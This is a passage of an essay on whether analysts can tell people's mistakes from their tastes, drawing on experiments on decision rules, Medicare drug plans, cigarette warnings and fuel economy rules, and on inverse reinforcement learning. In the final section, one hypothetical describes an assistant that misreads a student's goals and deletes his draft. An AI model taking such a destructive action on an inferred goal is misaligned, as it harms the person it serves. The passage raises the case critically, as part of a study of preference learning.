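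In the first of these, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Sixty of them broke Savage's rule at the start and 61 broke it at the end, but they were not all the same people. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the original 60 to obey the rule. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it to break it in the way he defended. An experimenter who had presented only Savage's argument would have reported a success for expected utility theory.

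### Endorsing a rule, breaking it and choosing again

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid relying on an expert's argument. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They explained each rule with pictures in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles. Under transitivity, for instance, someone who picked blue over orange and orange over green would get blue over green. If a subject selected a rule, it determined such choices for her, with real money at stake. Otherwise she made them herself.

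The list contained six standard rules, their six opposites and six meaningless rules as filler. The opposite of transitivity would give her green over blue. About 85 per cent of subjects selected each standard rule, and about 10 per cent selected each opposite. In their online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 39 per cent of subjects selected all six standard rules and no opposites, while one subject selected all twelve.

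Subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, taken from earlier studies because they tended to provoke violations of the rules. Those who had selected a rule as one they wanted to follow broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not selected it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, each subject saw every conflict between a rule she had selected and the gambles she had chosen. She could change her choice of gambles, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

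| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question returns (consistency) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| A third option doesn't change which of two is better (irrelevant alternatives) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a prize that both gambles share doesn't matter (branch independence) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
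| Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't matter (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with better chances of winning more (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects both dropped the rule and changed their gambles, or changed their gambles and still broke the rule.

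When subjects revise a rule or a choice to remove a conflict between the two, Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revision as evidence of an earlier mistake, because by then the subjects know more about what the rule implies. On this reading, people who endorsed a rule and then broke it had chosen the wrong gamble about half the time and had endorsed the wrong rule much less often.

The 37 per cent of conflicts that subjects left alone are harder to classify. Tiredness may explain some of them. In a version of the experiment where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last. But a person can also believe in a rule generally and still make an exception, as when someone who believes in punctuality stays to finish a good conversation.

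The results partly support Savage, since many people do treat an inconsistency as a slip. But an analyst can't infer the corrected preference from them, because a subject, like Savage, can usually become consistent by changing either answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their experiment was not designed to show whether revised choices were more or less cautious than the originals, which the doctor who has to value an unconscious patient's back pain would need to know.

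### How much of the revision is compliance

A student may change her answers because she thinks the researchers want her to. The instructions were neutral and said there were no right answers, but the screen listed her own picks under "You chose" and the rule's pick under "We choose". Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules, worded the same way as the standard ones, partly to measure this pressure. Subjects changed their gambles to fit an opposite rule in 20 per cent of conflicts, compared with 47 per cent for the standard rules. Pressure, confusion or a liking for rules can therefore produce some revision, but much less than the standard rules did.

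Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants changed their gambles to fit the independence rule as often as they changed them to fit its opposite (31 per cent of conflicts in each case). People online may have been paying less attention, but this result gives no reason to think that the revisions in favour of independence expressed what people really wanted.

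Careful thinkers did not favour independence either. The online participants also took a test of ten puzzles designed to measure whether people reflect before answering. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27 per cent and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are hard to interpret. But if reflection led people towards expected utility theory, one would expect high scorers to favour independence more than low scorers did.

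The original test gave more weight to people who broke many rules and to rules with more questions. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, correcting for this and testing each rule separately. They found that subjects revised their gambles to fit a rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The lack of a significant difference for the consistency rule means little, because hardly anyone had selected its opposite, which left almost nothing to compare.

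Bayle and his co-authors also tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. People who selected the rule and then broke it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically reliable but much smaller than in the original laboratory experiment, where the same measure gave 71 and 17 per cent. More worryingly, 51 per cent of the new participants selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many did not understand what they were endorsing.

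Nielsen and Rehbeck offer two explanations for why people don't correct violations of independence. People may reject the rule, or it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it. If they reject it, an analyst who imposes it is replacing their standard with her own. If they don't understand it, nobody yet knows whether they would accept it. The evidence is thinnest for branch independence, the rule closest to Savage's own correction, because Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about it only once.

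Repeating the questions is less intrusive and also has modest effects. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) followed people's choices over five rounds. The share who violated independence fell from 32 to 25 per cent, and violations of most other rules fell too. But the share who were not always willing to choose stayed the same. Perhaps this is because some people, like SuperReasoner, have no ranking of certain options, though they may also have found some questions too tedious to answer.

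### When there is a reason to break the rule

Subjects in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment saw a sensible rule alongside an absurd one, and nothing drew their attention to reasons for breaking the sensible one. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the absurd rules and used gambles in which people might have a reason to break a rule. In one gamble, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100.

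| | 1 to 18 | 19 to 38 | 39 to 80 | 81 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. Option A also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent for Option B, so the dominance rule favours A. But someone who takes A and sees the number 90 come up will get nothing and know that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the equivalent of B. The dominance rule can't settle whether it is a mistake to pay a little to avoid such regret, because that depends on what people may reasonably care about.

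Herweg and colleagues let subjects reconsider all the relevant choices, including choices that broke no rule and choices by people who had never endorsed the rule. They called a violation a mistake if the subject changed her gambles to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it. They called it intentional if she kept her gambles and ended up not endorsing the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify only about half of the subjects, of whom 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one intentionally.

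The results of this experiment also depend on how the gambles are presented. Herweg and his co-authors showed some subjects the gambles in a table like the one above because it makes the potential regret easy to see. Earlier research had found that regret affects choices much less when the same gambles are described in words, so they showed another group a verbal version as a check. A subject who never understood a rule, and therefore didn't endorse it, would also look as though she had broken it on purpose.

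Even so, the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck's clearest successes involve simple slips that people mostly don't defend, such as answering the same question in two different ways. Rules about how to trade off risks are different: far fewer people adopt them after seeing what they require, and many reject them when they can see a reason to break them. The formula that corrects patients' answers to health surveys relies on expected utility theory as a whole, including the independence rule that people seem least willing to adopt. Advocates of the formula therefore can't justify it by saying patients would accept the correction if someone explained it to them.

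### People who pay to be restrained

There is better evidence that people want correction in matters of self-control, because some borrowers and smartphone users ask for it. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday, and many people take out another to repay the first. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman offered customers of a large American payday lender a reward for staying out of such debt over the following weeks, and measured how much the customers valued the offer.

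An invented borrower, Rosa, shows why the valuation is informative. She thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of avoiding new loans, or 50 per cent if she is offered $100 for doing so. The offer would therefore pay her $50 on average. If she trusts her future decisions, it is worth less than that to her, because she will sometimes go without a loan she wanted in order to earn the money. A reasonable figure would be about $40. If she values the offer at $55, she must also value the pressure it puts on her to borrow less.

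Borrowers valued the offer significantly more than they would have if they had trusted their future decisions. Most were also realistic about how likely they were to borrow again, and only the least experienced quarter underestimated it. The experts the researchers consulted had expected borrowers in general to be far too optimistic.

This supports purification better than the gambles do, since borrowers had an opinion about their own later choices and put a price on it. But Bernheim and Rangel's objection still applies, because the valuation is another choice made in advance. Rosa may be right to want less debt when she fills in the survey, and also right to borrow when her electricity supplier threatens to cut her off. The study also doesn't support banning payday loans, which made borrowers worse off in its model, though limits on repeat borrowing might help them.

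Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied a milder form of restraint in *Digital Addiction* (2022), giving some participants an app that let them limit their own future screen time. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but people with the app used their phones substantially less. Being in a study of phone use may have made them feel they should cut down. Since they chose their own limits, though, this pressure can explain less of the result than it could in a study where a researcher showed people a rule and pointed out that they had broken it.

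The researchers estimate that problems of self-control cause 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on a model which assumes that the limits people set in advance show what they really want. The experiment itself doesn't require this assumption, and Sugden could welcome the app because it adds an option to the phone without removing any. A compulsory limit would fail his criterion. It would also apply to people who set no limit for themselves. Some of them are content with their habits, but the study found that people were partly unaware of their own lack of self-control, so a regulator could not assume that all of them were.

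## Can an analyst tell a mistake from a taste? Drug plans, cigarettes and cars

Payday borrowers and smartphone users told researchers what they thought of their own later choices, but most policies apply to people who haven't given such opinions. When one of these people makes an odd choice, an outsider has to judge whether it was a mistake or reflects an unusual taste. American economists and officials have argued about this in the cases of drug insurance, cigarettes and cars.

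### Forty drug plans and one list of prescriptions

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65. In 2006 it began to cover prescription drugs through Part D, in which private insurers compete for members. A typical member could choose among more than 40 plans. Each plan charged a premium and paid part of her drug bills. The standard plan stopped paying once her drug bills for the year reached about $2,500 and started again above $5,100. Some plans covered this gap, known as the donut hole, for a higher premium.

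Choosing a drug plan looks much like choosing an electricity tariff, since a member takes the same pills whichever insurer pays for them. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records for 477,393 people to calculate what each person's prescriptions would have cost under every plan on offer. Only 12.2 per cent had chosen the cheapest plan, and the average member could have saved 30.9 per cent of her spending on premiums and drugs. Some members may have paid extra for protection against an expensive year, but a typical member could still have saved 23.3 per cent without taking on more risk.

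To find out what had led people astray, Abaluck and Gruber estimated how much weight members gave to each aspect of a plan:

score = a × premium + b × expected out-of-pocket costs + c × risk + d × advertised features + e × quality rating + an unexplained remainder.

A well-informed member would make a equal to b, because a dollar costs her the same whether it goes to the insurer or the pharmacist. She would set d to zero, because features such as donut-hole cover matter to her only if they change what she pays. Actual members did neither, and in one version of the model a dollar of premium weighed about seven times as much as a dollar of out-of-pocket costs.

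Suppose a hypothetical member, Edith, is choosing between two drug plans. The first has a premium of $240 and would leave her with $700 in drug bills, a total of $940. The second has a premium of $400 and would leave her with $350 in bills, a total of $750. If she counts only a seventh of her drug bills, the plans seem to cost $340 and $450, so she picks the first and pays $190 more than she would have under the second.

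Abaluck and Gruber then rescored everyone's choices with a formula that weighted premiums and out-of-pocket costs equally and otherwise counted only risk and the quality rating. By this measure, members would have been better off by 27 per cent of their total costs if each had chosen the best plan for them.

### What the formula leaves out

Edith may have had a reason for choosing the first plan. Perhaps the insurer answers the phone promptly, or her late husband used it for years and never had a claim refused. Pharmacy records don't contain this information, so it goes into the unexplained remainder. The second formula leaves that remainder out, so the whole $190 looks like a mistake.

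Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in a comment also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, looked instead for choices that no reasonable taste could explain. They counted a choice as a clear mistake only if another plan was better in some respect and no worse in any other. They found that 79 per cent of enrolment decisions between 2006 and 2010 were consistent with the basic axioms of consumer theory, assuming people were fully informed.

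In their reply, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) objected that almost any choice can pass this test. A member passes even if she gives up thousands of dollars in savings for a plan with a very slightly higher quality rating. Abaluck and Gruber found that more than 5 per cent of members could have saved over $1,000. The objection is fair, because the 79 per cent is the share of choices that some set of tastes could justify, and the share that members' actual tastes did justify may be much smaller.

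The two sides also disagreed about how strong those tastes would have to be. Ketcham and his co-authors calculated that the median member needed to value the unrecorded features of her plan at only $47. Abaluck and Gruber answered with the example of a member who chooses plan A over plan B, which is $10 cheaper and slightly safer, and over plan C, which is $300 cheaper and just as safe. A $10 liking for A explains why she rejected B, but only a liking worth more than $300 explains why she also rejected C. By their method the median came to $166. In their *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber* (2016), Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers replied that they had meant the $47 only as a lower bound. They put the median between $47 and $138, and noted that even $138 was less than a tenth of what the average member spent.

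In one test, Ketcham and his co-authors added to the model the letters and digits of the code that identified each plan in the government's data. The codes were encrypted and told members nothing about their cover, but some of the letters and digits appeared to affect people's choices. In Abaluck and Gruber's own rerun, members seemed to value an extra "d" in the code at $31 and an extra "x" at minus $71, compared with $13 for covering one more of the 100 most popular drugs.

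No one chooses a drug plan because its code contains the letter "d". Abaluck and Gruber suggested that the codes might reflect the order in which insurers applied to join the scheme, and that popular plans applied early. They also noted that most real features mattered far more than any letter. Full donut-hole cover, for example, was worth $351. But if a code can stand in for something that made plans popular, the model left that factor out, and the second formula treats whatever the model leaves out as error.

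In their reply, Abaluck and Gruber recalculated the average loss in 2006 with better data and showed how much it depends on which parts of members' unexplained preferences are counted as genuine. "Brand" here means an insurer's general popularity, after allowing for its prices and other recorded features.

| What the analyst accepts as a real benefit, besides cost, risk and quality rating | Average loss, share of costs | Average loss |
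|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 19.6% | $272 |
| Unexplained remainder | 16.4% | not given |
| Brand | 24.3% | $308 |
| Brand and unexplained remainder | 9.4% | $134 |

Oddly, the loss rises when only brand counts. The model uses an insurer's popularity as evidence that everyone would benefit from belonging to it, so it may count people who chose another insurer as worse off, even if they had private reasons for their choice. Those reasons are included only when the remainder is counted too.

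So about half of the estimated loss, or about two thirds by Ketcham and his co-authors' calculations, depends on treating brand and the remainder as mistakes. Abaluck and Gruber conceded that their assumption about unobserved features was "quantitatively important". They also withdrew part of their earlier evidence. In 2011 they had reported that people with high drug bills were hardly more likely than others to buy donut-hole cover, but the complete data showed that they were more likely to buy it.

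Abaluck and Gruber still had some grounds for their assumption. They looked for reasons a sensible person might pay more for a plan, such as mail-order delivery, a wider choice of pharmacies, or looser rules on getting the insurer's approval for a drug. Allowing for these barely changed the estimated loss. They suspected that brand loyalty mostly reflects inattention or a rule of thumb about which companies are financially safe. They may be right, but they inferred this from failing to find a better explanation.

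The remaining $134 is harder to dismiss as taste. It depends mainly on the claim that a dollar of premium should count the same as a dollar of drug bills, and a member who dreads an unexpectedly large bill should give drug bills more weight, not less. A field experiment that Abaluck and Gruber describe also provides direct evidence. Jeffrey Kling and colleagues told people what each plan would cost them, based on their past prescriptions, and those people were more likely to switch plans and tended to end up with lower costs. Ketcham and his co-authors would also supplement choice data with surveys of what people know about the market.

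Many older Americans also seem to have recognised the difficulty. In a 2006 survey, 60 per cent agreed that Medicare should select a handful of plans to make choosing easier. That is close to the kind of request for protection that Sugden would accept. But officials would need to know which plans to keep, and Abaluck and Gruber found that removing plans at random would not help.

### How much a smoker loses by quitting

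Medicare's analysts could at least measure what each plan would cost, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to put a value on the enjoyment people get from cigarettes.

A 2009 law required the agency to put large graphic warnings on cigarette packets, and the agency had to publish an estimate of the costs and benefits. It added up the value of preventing illness and early death, then subtracted an allowance for the pleasure that quitters would lose. Economists call this a loss of "consumer surplus", the difference between what someone is willing to pay for a thing and its price.

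In the analysis of its 2010 proposal, the FDA deducted half of the health benefits. For the final rule in August 2011, it used what a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, calls a "compromise method", which deducted between 76 and 93 per cent. In its analysis of a later tobacco rule, the FDA used a "welfare gain ratio" of 30 per cent, which a public comment from the University of California, San Francisco, criticised as a 70 per cent discount. If quitting gives a smoker health worth $100,000 to him, the FDA would count a net gain of $50,000 under the first method, $7,000 to $24,000 under the second and $30,000 under the third.

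All of these percentages are based on the assumption that smokers are making a mistake. A man who knows the risks, gives them their proper weight and smokes anyway must value smoking, after paying for the cigarettes, at more than the health he loses. If a rule drives him to quit and he gains $100,000 of health, he gives up something worth more than that to him, so the right offset is over 100 per cent. An offset of 93 per cent means that the average quitter valued smoking at slightly less than the health he lost by it, and so was wrong to smoke.

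A group of economists met in early 2014 to review the FDA's method. In *An evaluation of the FDA's analysis of the costs and benefits* (2014), Chaloupka, Warner and colleagues concluded that the agency had substantially underestimated the benefits of the warnings and overestimated the costs. Their co-authors included Daron Acemoğlu, Thomas Schelling and Gruber, who also co-wrote the Medicare study. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which publicised the paper, quotes their conclusion that "nearly all" of the lost pleasure should be left out. They argued that many smokers don't enjoy smoking but are addicted, wish they had never started, and smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal.

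Slides published by Economics for Health (2012) give further reasons to distrust smokers' choices, since almost everyone who smokes began in adolescence, when people understand little about addiction. The UCSF comment asked the FDA to drop the discount altogether, for this rule and all later ones. By contrast, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the FDA of abandoning standard methodology by "tampering" with consumer surplus, and made the same accusation against the Australian government over its evaluation of plain packaging.

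There is a good case for keeping some reduction. Withdrawal is unpleasant, so it counts as a loss to someone who quits, even if it passes, but not to a teenager who never starts. Some smokers also enjoy smoking. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, a paper based on a 2014 national survey, reports high levels of regret and concludes that smokers "do not find smoking pleasurable". That conclusion is too strong, because a man of 60 may wish he had never started and still look forward to his cigarette after dinner. Now that he is addicted, he may also think that quitting is not worth the misery.

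A few contented smokers can have a large effect on the total. In a hypothetical case, a warning persuades ten people to quit, and each gains health worth $100,000. Eight smoked only to avoid withdrawal, and quitting costs each of them $10,000 in discomfort. The other two knew the risks and enjoyed smoking, and each loses enjoyment worth $120,000. Together the ten gain $1,000,000 and lose $320,000, so the offset should be 32 per cent. With one contented smoker instead of two, it would be 21 per cent.

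As with the soda tax, the people who matter are those who change their behavior because of the policy. A warning label probably persuades smokers who already wanted to quit more easily than those who love smoking, which supports a fairly low offset. But a contented smoker and one who is struggling to quit may each buy a packet a day, so the FDA can't learn from sales figures how many of each will quit. It needs to know whether smokers have tried to quit and whether they succeeded. A smoker who has paid for three courses of treatment and relapsed each time gives much better evidence of a mistake than one who says in a survey that he regrets smoking.

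### Fuel savings that buyers turned down

The fuel economy rules that Sunstein and Sugden argued about make cars more expensive to build. Most of the benefits officials count are the owners' savings on fuel, not the lower carbon emissions. A buyer could have had those savings without a rule by choosing a more economical car, so counting them in full assumes that he made a mistake or that nobody sold the car he wanted.

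The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi objected to this in *Overriding Consumer Preferences with Energy Regulations* (2013), which examined American rules for vehicles, clothes dryers, room air conditioners and light bulbs. The rules had a negligible effect on greenhouse gases. Most of the estimated benefits were savings to consumers, which officials could count only by presuming that consumers were irrational, and Gayer and Viscusi thought officials had not shown that they were. An engineer's calculation may leave out features that buyers care about, such as acceleration or luggage space, and differences in how far people drive.

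Some evidence suggests that buyers neglect fuel costs, but the estimates vary. The study of corrected fuel ratings found severe neglect. Hunt Allcott and Nathan Wozny (2014) used changes in petrol prices to estimate that buyers act as though a dollar of future fuel costs were worth 76 cents. James Sallee, Sarah West and Wei Fan (2016) compared used cars with different amounts of driving left in them and found that prices fully reflected fuel costs.

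A hypothetical example shows why the size of the neglect matters. A rule adds $1,000 to the price of a car and saves the owner $200 a year in fuel for 15 years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, those savings are worth $2,388 today. Lower emissions are worth another $300 to everyone else. If officials count the fuel savings in full, the rule has a net benefit of $1,688.

Some buyers could already have bought the economical version for an extra $1,000 and didn't. If such a buyer counts only 76 cents of each dollar saved, the true savings of $2,388 look like $1,815 to him, which is still $815 more than the extra price. He must have had some other reason for refusing, perhaps that the economical car is slow uphill, and that reason must be worth at least $815 to him. The rule can therefore gain him at most $2,388 − $1,000 − $815 = $573.

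| How much buyers neglect fuel costs | Owner's gain from the rule | Total, including $300 for lower emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Officials assume that refusing was pure error | $1,388 | $1,688 |
| By 24 cents in the dollar | at most $573 | at most $873 |
| Not at all | at most 0 | at most $300 |

The $573 is the 24 per cent of the fuel savings that the buyer overlooked. An analyst with a good estimate of the neglect can put an upper limit on the benefit without knowing what the buyer disliked about the car. The official method counts everything unexplained as a mistake, as Abaluck and Gruber's second formula does. The limit applies only to buyers who could have chosen the economical version. If no manufacturer offered it, a rule that forces them to make it could do more good.

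The White House budget office tells American agencies how to carry out such analyses in a document called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, the office asked them to discount future benefits at 3 and 7 per cent a year. A revision in November 2023 cut the main rate to 2 per cent and gave more prominence to behavioural biases as a reason to regulate. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

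The reinstated version allows officials to count consumers' mistakes, and it accepts that people can process information badly even when they have enough of it. The higher discount rates probably matter more for cars. The hypothetical owner's fuel savings are worth $2,570 at 2 per cent but $1,822 at 7 per cent. An analyst who uses a high rate assumes that buyers have good reasons for caring less about later savings, such as expensive car loans, and so attributes less of their behaviour to neglect.

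The rules have also become weaker. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel economy standards to zero, and in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The dispute about fuel savings also matters when an agency removes a standard, because the agency has to decide whether drivers' higher fuel bills count as a cost. They do if the standard corrected a real mistake, but if drivers knew what they were doing, they get something they wanted more in return for most of the extra fuel.

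### When people choose for others

In all three disputes, the analyst has to interpret a gap between what people chose and what a formula recommends. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied how people do this when they control someone else's options. Some participants in their experiment acted as choice architects, deciding which payments another participant, the chooser, could pick from. The payments differed in size and date, so a chooser could, for example, take a smaller sum early or wait for a larger one.

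The architects could offer advice and leave every option open, but many removed the impatient options, believing that this made the choosers better off.

An architect might justify this by present bias when one payment is immediate, since someone who takes $10 today may regret not waiting for $15. But the architects also removed impatient options when all the payments lay in the future. Present bias can't explain why someone prefers $10 in a month to $15 in two months, so by the usual standards of behavioural economics an analyst should respect that choice.

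Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels then compared two ways architects might project their own outlook onto other people. An architect who always takes early money and wishes she could resist it might assume that others have the same weakness and, to protect them, remove the option that tempts her. The researchers call this mistakes-projective paternalism. The data did not fit this explanation. The architects instead behaved as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own aspirations, which the researchers call ideals-projective paternalism.

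People who intervened in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies, so the behaviour is probably not just an effect of the unusual setting. It makes the planner's knowledge problems worse. Rizzo and Whitman worry that planners know too little about other people's preferences, and a planner who fills that gap with her own ideals may not notice it. The architects in the experiment meant well, so good intentions are no safeguard.

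The participants were not officials, and they had little information about the choosers. A regulator with pharmacy records for half a million people has much more information. But the records leave part of each choice unexplained, and in the Medicare study the estimated loss roughly doubled when the analyst treated that part as a mistake.

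## Why behaviour alone cannot show an AI system what a person wants

Like Medicare's analysts, an AI system that learns people's goals from their behaviour has trouble telling mistakes from tastes, and more records of the same kind do not solve this problem.

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and the computer searches for behaviour with a high total score. Good reward functions are hard to write for complicated tasks, so inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. An assistant could then pursue that person's goals in situations they have never faced.

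Most methods assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. In the common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If one lunch is worth 2 to someone and another is worth 1, she picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

Random slips average out over many choices, but systematic mistakes don't. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would infer that he underestimated the work. A program that wrongly attributed his behaviour to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

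Inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour is preference purification done by computer. The reward function takes the place of latent preferences, and the program has to separate it from the errors that make the person's behaviour depart from his goals.

### Four explanations of a slice of cake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a goal combined with a "planner". The goal is a reward function. The planner, which contains all the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses, turns any goal into a complete pattern of behaviour. A goal and a planner fit a person if together they produce what that person does in every situation.

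Suppose Oscar has cake at a café every afternoon, although the café also sells apples.

| What Oscar wants | How he chooses | What he takes | What would serve him better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake is worth 8 to him and an apple 3 | He takes whatever is worth more | Cake | Cake |
| Cake is worth −8 and an apple −3 | He takes whatever is worth less | Cake | Apple |
| Cake gives 6 in pleasure and costs 5 in later health, an apple gives 3 and costs nothing | He counts later effects at half their weight | Cake (3.5 against 3) | Apple (3 against 1) |
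| Nothing, so both are worth 0 | He takes cake out of habit | Cake | Neither |

Further observation can rule out a particular version of an explanation. If Oscar also chose cake when ordering a week ahead, a weakness for immediate pleasure would no longer explain his choices. But the analyst could say instead that Oscar underestimates what cake does to his health. The analyst can always revise the explanation like this, because any goal can be paired with a planner that ignores the goal and reproduces what Oscar does.

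Asking Oscar what he wants doesn't solve this problem, because his answers are also behaviour. A man who always acts against his own goals might also misreport them.

An assistant that picked the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, there is some goal for which its loss is at least half the largest possible. If the most it could cost Oscar is £100, it can't rule out costing him £50 or more. This is a worst case and doesn't show that such a loss is likely.

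### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The second row of the table looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether choosing the simplest explanation would identify the right pair of goal and planner. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

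1. Running any pair that fits Oscar produces his behaviour. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for his behaviour into an absurd pair that fits. One has a goal that values nothing and a planner that ignores goals. Another awards Oscar a point for doing whatever he in fact does, and has him maximise points. A third deducts a point for the same thing and has him minimise points.
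3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. Now take the true pair, reverse every value in the goal, and have the planner reverse them again before acting. Oscar's behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer, but the goal is the opposite of the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the pair most people would recognise as true is much more complex than the absurd ones. That pair would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine.

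That conjecture is open to doubt, because the shortest program that reproduces Oscar's behaviour might work by representing his goals and biases. The true pair would then be nearly as simple as the absurd ones. But simplicity still wouldn't single out the true pair, and the fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture. A strict simplicity rule might favour whichever pair was a few symbols shorter, but a difference that small could depend on the programming language.

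Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that people have a settled ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that Oscar has a settled goal and show that his behaviour still doesn't reveal it, so the two objections are independent.

People routinely infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how well they pursue it. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no one can derive them from observation alone.

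Evidence about how someone decides can also help show what they want. In one example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both goals, but if we could inspect her decision procedure, we could see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. Bernheim and Rangel ask for similar evidence, about attention and memory, before an analyst sets a choice aside. To get such evidence from a human brain, however, we would first have to know what each signal stood for.

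### Learning the mistakes from data

Before this result appeared, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had described a program with some assumptions about human error built in. The program allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23.

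In a simulated neighbourhood, a "naive" walker sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The researchers then used the model to infer preferences from routes. In one case, a walker went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

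Of fifty people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent inferred that the walker preferred the café. This is some evidence that the program reasons as onlookers do, but the onlookers may be wrong. The model also defines the walker's preference as what she would choose without discounting, which assumes an answer to the question about temptation that Bernheim and Rangel left open.

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to allow for, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from data by training a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns goals into behaviour. To avoid the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the researchers know the person's goals in some tasks or that the person is close to rational.

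The demonstrators were programs moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the programs were impatient, short-sighted or overconfident. For each method, the researchers calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

| What the method assumes about the demonstrator | Average share of the available reward |
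|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| Unknown bias, with goals known in some tasks | 90% |
| Unknown bias, but close to rational | 85–86% |
| Unknown bias, with neither assumption | −4% to 3% |

The methods in the last row were nearly useless for finding goals but predicted behaviour well. With a rational demonstrator, one of them predicted 72 per cent of moves on new grids, against 64 per cent when the same method started by assuming the demonstrator was nearly rational. So predicting someone's choices well is poor evidence that a system has identified what she wants.

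Learning the bias also had a drawback. When the demonstrator was rational, the neural networks recovered about 87 per cent of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. They did not use human demonstrators, and they said it was a very strong assumption that people have the same bias across many tasks.

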